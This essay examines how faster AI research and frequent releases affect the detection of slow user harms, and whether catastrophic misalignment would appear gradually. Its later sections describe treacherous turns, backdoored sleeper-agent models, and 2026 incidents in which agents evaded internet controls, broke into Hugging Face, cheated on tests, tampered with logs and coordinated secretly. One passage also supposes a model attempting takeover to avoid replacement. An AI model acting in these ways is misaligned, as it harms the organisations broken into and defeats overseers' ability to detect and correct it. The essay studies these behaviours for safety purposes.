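AI companies increasingly use AI systems to write code, run experiments and analyse results, which could make their research several times faster. Faster research can help a company notice a slow harm, trace its cause and fix it sooner, but it can't shorten the time the harm takes to develop, which depends on how quickly people forget, form habits and grow up. If the company also releases new models more often, it may have released far more of them by the time it learns what harm the first one did.

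### From 270 days to 189

Suppose, as an illustration, that a chatbot causes a harm that takes 180 days to develop, and that the developer then needs 60 days to notice it and establish the cause and 30 days to correct it. The total delay is 270 days. If AI tools make the developer's work ten times faster, those 90 days become 9, and the delay falls by 30% to 189 days. Even if the work were instant, the delay would still be 180 days, because the harm takes that long to develop.

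Engineers know this rule as Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl. If a fraction p of a job can go s times faster and the rest can't, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is 90/270, or one-third, and s is 10, so the whole process runs 1.43 times as fast. That factor stays below 1.5 however large s becomes.

The gain is much bigger when a harm develops quickly and the developer is slow to notice it. For a harm that develops in nine days, about as fast as Allan Brooks's delusion, the same tenfold speedup would cut the delay from 99 days to 18.

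For slower harms, the example may overstate the time saved, because it assumes the developer already has a comparison group. To prove the cause without one, the developer might have to wait another 180 days for the harm to develop again. The delay would then be 450 days at ordinary speed and 369 days with the faster laboratory, a cut of only 18%.

Still, a modest cut in the delay can prevent a lot of harm. Suppose 1,000 people start using the chatbot every day, and everyone who uses it for 180 days is harmed. If the fix arrives on day 270, the 90,000 people who joined in the first 90 days have already been harmed. If faster laboratory work brings the fix forward to day 189, only about 9,000 have. That removes 30% of the delay and prevents 90% of the cases, provided that the fix works and that people who had used the chatbot for less than 180 days recover.

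### The same delay counted in models

If the company releases a new model every 60 days, a delay of 270 days spans 4.5 models. But faster research may speed up releases too. If everything in the laboratory runs ten times faster, the delay falls to 189 days and a new model comes out every 6 days, so the delay spans more than 31 models.

| Speed of laboratory work | Days until the harm is corrected | Days between models | Delay counted in models |
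|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 270 | 60 | 4.5 |
| 2 times faster | 225 | 30 | 7.5 |
| 5 times faster | 198 | 12 | 16.5 |
| 10 times faster | 189 | 6 | 31.5 |

If a laboratory works s times as fast, the delay is 3s + 1.5 models. The 3s is the number of models released during the 180 days in which the harm develops, so it grows as the laboratory speeds up. The other 1.5 are released while the laboratory works on the fault, and that number stays constant because a laboratory that investigates faster also releases faster.

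A 60-day interval between model releases is realistic today, but a six-day interval is an extrapolation. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches blog post critical of Anthropic, reports that the company released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026 and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, 48 days later.

Shorter release cycles make it harder to find the cause. If a new model came out every six days, someone who fell ill on day 180 would have used 30 models, and it would be hard to tell from her history which one was responsible. Companies also often keep older models available, so by the time a developer understood the first model, it might have to check and repair dozens of others, whose users would be at different points in their own 180 days.

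Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) make the general version of this argument in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*. They warn that automated research could speed up AI progress without speeding up human and institutional responses, and that understanding a new technology's effects already takes years. They also think safety research may be harder to speed up than capabilities research, because it is harder to measure whether a system has become safer. In the example, if releases came ten times faster but investigation only twice as fast, the delay would span 37.5 models.

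Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence for such acceleration is limited, and that rapid progress could also prompt governments to act. They recommend that companies separately measure how much AI speeds up safety work and capabilities work. For slow harms, a company could also record how long each investigation takes, from the first complaint to the correction.

### Can AI spot the first reports in days?

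Rowe and colleagues claim that their method of sorting Reddit posts shortens detection "from months to days". Their best evidence is posts about grief over lost AI companions. The weekly count of these posts jumped in August 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 and at first withdrew GPT-4o, and again in February 2026, when it retired GPT-4o for good. The researchers report that the effect was visible in their data within days.

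This case suits their method because the grief had a sudden, dated cause and users knew what had upset them. The attachment behind it could have been growing for months. In one post the researchers paraphrase, a user thanked a retired model for six months of companionship. Monitoring found the grief quickly, but it would not have shown in that user's second month how badly they would take losing the model in the seventh.

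The researchers also analysed the posts afterwards and did not compare their method's speed with that of any other. The evidence existed in the posts within days, but a team watching at the time might not have picked it out. About 45% of the posts they collected involved ordinary user frustration, and only 1.5% were about losing a companion.

Rowe and colleagues point out that detection still has to wait until people choose to describe what happened to them. Someone in the middle of a delusion may describe a discovery instead of a harm, and someone losing a skill may not know it. More than 70% of the posts concerned harm to the writer, while harms to society were rare. A system that relies on such posts might well have picked up delusional spirals before August 2025, but it would be much worse at noticing that a profession had stopped training beginners.

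Agents are better suited to automated monitoring because they leave detailed logs. Chan and colleagues note that people would not accept continuous monitoring of their work, but developers can monitor agents this way. A second AI system could compare an agent's notes with the original documents every night and find a false entry the next morning. That would remove most of the time it takes to notice a failure. Some errors depend on the number of steps an agent has taken, and developers can make these appear somewhat sooner by running the steps faster.

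### When lessons carry over to the next model

The count of 31 models overstates the problem if they all share the fault. Suppose they all learned to flatter users because of the same feedback signal. Someone who used them in turn over 180 days would have been flattered throughout, and the developer could study the whole series as one product. Removing the signal would help every later model.

How long a lesson about a failure stays useful depends on how much each model differs from the last. If each new model has a 95% chance of keeping the trait that caused the harm, the trait has a 77% chance of surviving five updates but only a 20% chance of surviving 31. Losing the trait would be good for users, but the company would have spent half a year learning about a fault its models no longer had, and a later model might have introduced another. However, a model released six days after the last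 one may differ very little from it, so 31 such updates could change the model about as much as three or four ordinary ones.

Findings about people should carry over to new models better than findings about a particular model. Users in Kirk and colleagues' trial tired of a warm chatbot over a month, and a developer could reasonably expect the same of its next warm chatbot, even one built on a different model.

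Findings from an older model don't carry over when the new model changes what users are exposed to. A company might follow people for a year as they use a text chatbot that forgets each conversation, and find little attachment. It would still know little about attachment to a chatbot that speaks aloud, remembers a user's divorce and asks how the hearing went. The four-week trials of memory and voice are too short to show what happens over a year. Autonomy also changes the kind of harm, because an agent that is wrong about a user's finances can move her money as well as give her bad advice.

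Each such feature starts a new 180-day wait. If a major one arrives every 540 days, the company can learn its effects in 270 days, before the next arrives. If research runs ten times faster and a major feature arrives every 54 days, the company still needs 189 days to learn its effects, and three more arrive in that time. People would then be using combinations of features that nobody had studied for long enough.

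### Acting before the full effect is known

A developer can change a product without a complete explanation of the failure. It can suggest breaks after two hours, switch memory off by default or stop a companion chatbot from sending messages at night. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, recommends that companies adopt rough safety commitments early and keep revising them, because research on AI risk could easily take decades to mature. He was writing about risks to international security, but the reasoning applies at least as well to a limit on session length, which a company can reverse in an afternoon and keep in place as its models change.

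A precaution chosen without evidence may do nothing or, like the drugs that suppressed extra heartbeats, make matters worse. For example, toning down the warmest chatbot in Kirk and colleagues' trial to a moderate setting could have increased attachment. Early limits are therefore most useful when they are easy to reverse and when the company first applies them to a random half of users to find out whether they work.

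### Staged release with a group held back

Companies often release a product in stages, perhaps to 1% of users, then 10%, then everyone. If the whole process takes two weeks, it will catch only faults that appear in that time. To find slower faults, the company has to keep some users at an earlier stage for much longer.

The company could avoid the second 180-day wait by holding back a comparison group. When it adds persistent memory, for example, it could randomly keep 5% of new users without it for a year and ask both groups the same monthly questions about sleep, friends and mood. The comparison would then be ready when the first cases appeared.

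Frequent releases make it harder to compare old and new models over long periods. Users kept on an old model for 189 days would miss 31 newer ones, and many would switch to a rival product. For those who stayed, the comparison would mix the effects of all 31 updates. Holding back one feature while updating the model for everyone avoids both problems, but it measures only that feature's effect.

The company can also let a small group start first. Suppose the harm begins after 180 days of use, 10,000 volunteers start on day 0, and the company corrects the harm on day 270. People who start 90 days after the volunteers will reach 180 days of use just as the correction arrives. The volunteers therefore need a head start of only 90 days, the time the company takes to respond, rather than the full 180. With the tenfold faster laboratory, nine days is enough. This is probably the best use of faster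 research on slow harms, because it greatly shortens the delay that a cautious release requires.

The calculation treats the harm as arriving all at once. A person who has been drifting away from friends for 179 days has already been harmed, and turning off a feature may not bring the friends back. Some people in the larger group will also react sooner than anyone among the 10,000. A longer head start allows for both the gradual harm and the earlier reactions.

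### Buying time by slowing development

The other way to keep the delay from spanning too many models is to release them less often. If the laboratory investigates ten times faster but still releases a model every 60 days, the 189-day delay spans about three models, fewer than the 4.5 in the original example.

The most prominent recent argument for slowing AI development is *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He argued in September that AI's ability to build its own successors, known as recursive self-improvement, could advance faster than people's ability to understand and control it. He was also alarmed by the cyberattack that a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He wrote that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if developers used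 it to improve alignment, and would also leave more time for public debate.

Amodei's argument is mainly about controlling powerful systems. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* lists his priorities for the extra time as better operations, alignment, interpretability (working out what happens inside models) and testing. None of these requires following users for months, but an extra year would also help with slow harms. It is long enough for one 270-day cycle at ordinary speed, or nearly two of 189 days, so a company could correct a harm and see whether the correction had lasted. It would make little difference for a harm that takes five years to develop.

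In November, Anthropic said it would wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research meant to make future models more capable. The wait could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Tech Trenches reports that Amodei also wants the law to require every leading developer to wait 60 to 90 days, and that Anthropic has delayed the start of its next large training run by at least six weeks.

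The 14-day rule restricts research but not public release, so it would affect slow harms only by delaying later models. If each model needed the previous one's help and one model were released per waiting period, a 14-day wait would allow 13.5 models in 189 days, a 60-day wait about three, and a 90-day wait about two. In practice, developers could keep using older models during the wait, so the real effect would be smaller.

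Critics think the waits are far too short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposes for the sake of argument that six more generations of models separate the start of recursive self-improvement from a critical level of capability. Six waits of 14 days would total 84 days, less than half of the 180 days in the example. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) argues on behalf of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slowdown and probably an agreement with China. Tech Trenches also objects that outsiders can't check the delay to the training run because only Anthropic knows the original date.

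### The costs of waiting

Delaying AI also harms the people it would have helped. Amodei writes in the September essay that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. In an example of a smaller benefit, students who used the Flourish app became less lonely over six weeks. A rule requiring a year-long study of users before release would have denied them that help while researchers looked for a harm that may not exist.

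Delaying a release may also fail to produce the missing evidence. A chatbot kept in the laboratory for 180 days has no users during that time, so a harm that takes 180 days of use to develop would still appear only 180 days after release. OpenAI found its long-running model's unwanted behaviour only after staff began to use it. A pause helps with slow harms only if some people are using the current product, and somebody is measuring its effects on them, while the company holds back the next one.

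Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because the models of the day were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. This reasoning may not apply to harms that develop in people. A company that had started following a few thousand new users in 2023 would now have more than three years of records on their habits and friendships, including from before they relied on AI.

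A company that slows down alone may also lose users to a rival that doesn't, and their exposure would continue with the rival's product. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wants governments to set limits for the whole industry, though he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build it first. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he also urges companies to agree on voluntary standards until laws are in place, with outside evaluators working inside each company to check that it complies. These evaluators could check for slow harms too, by confirming that a company really has withheld a new feature from its comparison group.

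## Would catastrophic misalignment surface slowly?

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals or behaves in ways that its developers and users did not intend. Misalignment would be catastrophic if it killed most people or permanently took control of the future away from them. Nobody has seen this happen, so predictions of how quickly it would appear rest on arguments and a few much smaller incidents.

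Some researchers expect people to hand over control a little at a time until they can't take it back. Others expect a dangerous system to behave well until it is able to take control. A third group expects smaller, visible failures to come first and give developers a chance to correct them. Whether watching today's systems for longer would reveal much about the danger depends on which group is right.

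### Handing over control a little at a time

AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a slow catastrophe in his 2019 post *What failure looks like*. Trial and error works well for goals that people can measure quickly, such as reducing reported crimes, but badly for what they actually want, which is less crime. Christiano expects machine learning to widen this gap because it can try far more strategies than people can.

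Suppose a city has 1,000 burglaries a year, and residents report 800 of them. The city puts an AI system in charge of reducing the number of reports, and five years later residents report 500. If the system did this by making reports tedious to file, there may still be 1,000 burglaries a year. Another year of police figures would make the system look even better, but a survey of households would reveal the problem within weeks.

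Christiano thinks that for a while people will notice such problems and choose better measures. Later, the systems will be so complex that people need more AI to correct them, and that AI will also pursue something easy to measure. People may never all agree that things have gone wrong, partly because they really will be getting richer.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control even if every AI system did what its owner asked. Governments and markets serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. AI could remove that need. A government that gets 90% of its revenue from taxes on wages has good reason to keep its people healthy and educated. It would have much less reason to do so if 90% came from taxes on AI companies instead. The paper cites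 states that live on oil revenue as a partial precedent.

The obvious remedy, taxing the AI companies to pay everyone an income, would leave people dependent on a government that no longer needed them. Pressure in one area also spreads to others, since companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the money on lobbying against limits. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

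On this view, the danger depends on how much control people have handed over and whether they could take it back. Observing one model for more months would reveal little, because it may be working as intended, so researchers would learn more by measuring institutions for years. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of economic output, the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and how much money those systems spend unsupervised. One existing baseline is wages and other payments for labour, which have made up about 60% of American output for over a century, so a large, lasting fall would stand out. Economists would still have to work out whether AI had caused the fall, which would not by itself show that people had lost political control.

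Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, add that delegation alone doesn't amount to disempowerment, because people may keep the right to decide, the means to replace the AI, and institutions that can change the arrangement. Disempowerment becomes permanent only when no realistic way back remains. A town council that lets an AI system draft its budget could have its staff write one without the system every few years to check that they still can, since the annual accounts would not show whether they had lost the ability.

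Critics of Kulveit and colleagues think people would fight back. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse, and show a society sliding towards disaster without meaningful opposition. People also react to what they expect. For example, customers who fear that a bank will fail can cause the failure by withdrawing their money. Fear of advanced AI could therefore cause conflict, or a change of course, well before the technology takes over much work.

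Jedlička can point to many historical cases of people resisting governments and employers. But those governments and employers needed people's work, taxes or military service. That need gave people power, which Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to weaken. Resistance is therefore likely to work best early on, when there is less evidence of harm to motivate it.

A slow build-up could also end suddenly. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes small disruptions that weaken a society until one critical event triggers a catastrophe. Christiano similarly worries that some AI systems will come to seek influence and behave well while that serves them. During a war or a major cyberattack, many of them could fail or stop cooperating at once. After years of growing dependence on them, people could be unable to recover, and the collapse might take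 only days.

### A fault that stays hidden until it can succeed

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the best-known version of this idea the "treacherous turn" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. As he puts it, "when dumb, smarter is safer; yet when smart, smarter is more dangerous." In an excerpt, *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, he imagines years in which better AI leads to fewer car crashes and fewer civilians hit by military robots, so people conclude that smarter AI is safer. Researchers then test a much more capable system in isolation, and it cooperates perfectly. Once it is strong enough, it stops cooperating and pursues its own aims.

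The system might be hiding a bad plan, or it might not have one yet. Bostrom gives the example of an AI whose goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. While it is weak, the best way to do this is to give useful answers and make money, so it has no bad plan for a test to find. When it becomes capable enough, it works out that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would make him happier still.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a related argument in *A Closer Look at Before and After*, part of the online companion to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Developers can safely test an AI only while it is too weak to kill everyone, but its good behaviour has to continue once it is strong enough to do so. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to testing whether a co-worker named Bob would make a good dictator by letting him play dictator of a town. Bob knows that the townspeople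 can still beat him up, so his good conduct is weak evidence of what he would do with an army.

A developer could try to trick a weaker model into believing it had a real chance to take over. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a model gullible enough to fall for this differs in important ways from one that can recognise a real opportunity.

The danger from catastrophic misalignment depends on the model's capability or opportunity, and more months of use provide neither. A fault that appears only in a more capable model won't show up in ten years of using today's model. If today's model already has the fault but lacks the opportunity to show it, an hour with the right access could reveal more than a year of ordinary use.

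A simple calculation shows how much clean test results should reassure a developer. Suppose the developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its model has a hidden fault, and tests the model every month. A sound model always passes. A faulty one gives itself away with probability s each month. After n clean months, the chance that the model is faulty is

0.1 × (1 − s)ⁿ / [0.1 × (1 − s)ⁿ + 0.9]

| Chance that a faulty model gives itself away in a given month | Chance that the model is faulty after 12 clean months | After 36 clean months |
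|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 10% |
| 1% | 9.0% | 7.2% |
| 5% | 5.7% | 1.7% |
| 20% | 0.8% | Less than 0.01% |

Much of the disagreement about treacherous turns is about how likely a faulty model is to slip. If it never slips, even three years of clean tests can't distinguish it from a safe model. If it has a one-in-five chance of slipping each month, it will very likely slip within a year, so a clean year is strong evidence that a model isn't faulty. If slips depend on the number of tasks, the developer can also run a year's worth of tasks in a day, but that won't help if the model slips only when it has a real chance of success.

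Experiments have shown that a hidden fault can survive training meant to remove bad behaviour. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told that it was 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. Anthropic researchers later found that simple measurements of such models' internal activity could predict when they were about to misbehave. That is encouraging, but the researchers had planted the fault and knew what to look for, and a fault that arose by accident might leave different traces.

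### Smaller failures first

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on alignment at OpenAI, thinks Yudkowsky and Soares draw too sharp a line between safe and dangerous systems. In *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, he argues that AI improves continuously and becomes better than people at different skills at different times. Companies also give successive models longer tasks and more responsibility.

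Barak extends the analogy to many Bobs, each doing real work, first as an intern, then as a manager and perhaps later as the mayor of a real town. For disaster to come without warning, every Bob would have to hide its intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else, which Barak finds very unlikely. He expects failures to grow in size, and says that if people still end in disaster, they will have "had many shots and missed them all".

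On this view, the danger grows with capability but is visible along the way, so observing weaker models is useful. Observing each new model and each new kind of work would be much more useful than watching the same model answer the same sort of questions for a fourth year.

One commenter on Barak's post replied that gradual progress doesn't remove the problem, because developers must still apply lessons from failures they survived to a situation in which a failure would kill them. Another described how warnings could stop if models above some level of ability can hide misalignment reliably and taking over requires a much higher level. Developers could catch and study only the models that were bad at hiding it, and those might differ in important ways from the models that hid it well.

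Barak doubts that a model would care only about taking over, identify with its successors and wait for one of them to act. A model that didn't identify with its successors might have a reason to act early. One of the commenters acknowledged that a model that expected its developer to replace it soon might attempt a takeover with a 10% chance of success. The attempt would probably fail, and the failure would serve as a warning.

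Even if progress is continuous, it may be too fast for people to learn from each step. Barak assumes that the length of tasks AI can complete roughly quadruples every year. If a dangerous system had to handle tasks 64 times as long as today's best model can, developers would have three years to study the models in between. If task length grew sixteenfold each year, they would have 18 months. They could see the same sequence of failures at the faster rate, but would have half as long to understand each one.

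Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that people would respond well to a warning. In *Will there be warning shots?*, they cite the 1967 fire that killed the Apollo 1 crew. Engineers understood the spacecraft well enough to find the probable causes and redesign it. AI developers usually retrain a model until the bad behaviour becomes rare, without finding out exactly what caused it. People might also draw the wrong lesson from a disaster caused by a fairly weak AI, for example that the AI made a foolish mistake and should be smarter.

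They add that the world has mostly dismissed warning signs, partly because many came from contrived laboratory tests. That claim is harder to maintain after 2026, when AI agents broke into real organisations and Anthropic's chief executive cited one of the attacks in calling for slower development. But concern after an incident doesn't show that anyone has corrected the underlying fault. Christiano also points out that developers who are good at stopping small failures may never see the medium-sized one that might be needed to justify an expensive response.

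### What AI agents did in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models' hacking skills with some of their usual safeguards reduced. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet, then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and Hugging Face's. An unreleased research model was mainly responsible.

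In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) reports that he and two METR staff members found that, within four hours, the agents had worked out how to cheat on the whole test. The agents then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept their cheating, and tried to tamper with logs. From 7 to 13 July, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately used an unauthorised message board.

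The cheating took hours and the wider effort took days, but people were slower to recognise what was happening. CyberScoop (2026) reported that OpenAI had found the behaviour behind the attack emerged in its research environment in May, more than two months earlier. OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

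When Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had detected and contained the attack, it didn't know whose agent was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI said its models had done it (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August.

Two other cases followed a similar pattern.

| Incident | When it happened | When it came to light |
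|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | July | Hugging Face announced it on 16 July, and OpenAI identified its own models on 21 July |
| Anthropic's models broke into three organisations during faulty tests | From April | Anthropic disclosed it on 30 July |
| OpenAI's agents gained access to an Australian Medicare portal | June | OpenAI learned of it in August |

Anthropic's case doesn't show how long discovery took, because a company may know about an incident for some time before disclosing it. For the Medicare portal, the table gives the month when OpenAI found out. Nothing in these cases suggests that the agents needed months of use to become capable of a break-in. The months passed mainly because people had not noticed, understood or reported what the agents had already done.

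The break-in at Hugging Face is the best evidence so far for Barak's view. Smaller failures appeared in May and a larger one in July, all before any catastrophe. But OpenAI had about two months to respond to the early signs and did not prevent the attack. According to CyberScoop, the company has since taken measures to prevent similar attacks, though only later models will show whether they work.

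The incident looks less like a treacherous turn, because although the agents did try to deceive the scoring system, they didn't wait until they were certain to get away with it. A Hugging Face employee who helped to investigate told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously. This is evidence against the idea that current models hide all their misbehaviour until they can win. It is much weaker evidence about future models, which may be better at judging when they will be caught. It also leaves out any incidents that nobody has discovered.

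Gradual disempowerment is harder to test with these cases because it concerns who makes decisions across a society over many years, which a single break-in can't show. The closest connection is that OpenAI had let many agents work with too little supervision, a small example of people handing over more than they could oversee.

None of the three incidents was catastrophic. They also can't be used to estimate how often a released product would behave the same way, because OpenAI had reduced its models' safeguards before the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in, and Anthropic's models acted in tests that people had set up wrongly. The 1,200 agents at OpenAI are closer to one case than to 1,200 independent ones, because they shared a message board and could copy one another.

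It is also unclear how much further the agents would have gone. According to The Decoder, METR wants future investigations to examine whether an agent would have done something more severe in other circumstances, and whether particular training runs caused the behaviour. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months. In its investigation of the Hugging Face attack, three people spent only six days in total at OpenAI, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

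According to a Lawfare review, Yudkowsky and Soares's book leaves three questions open, including what will happen before the first superhuman AI. Developers could learn something about this without waiting for another accident. One group could plant hidden faults in some copies of a model, as Hubinger and colleagues did, and a second group could monitor all the copies without knowing which are faulty. If the monitors found most of the faults within a month, a clean record would be stronger evidence that a model has no such faults. Developers would have to repeat the test with every major new model, because a more capable one might hide the same fault better.
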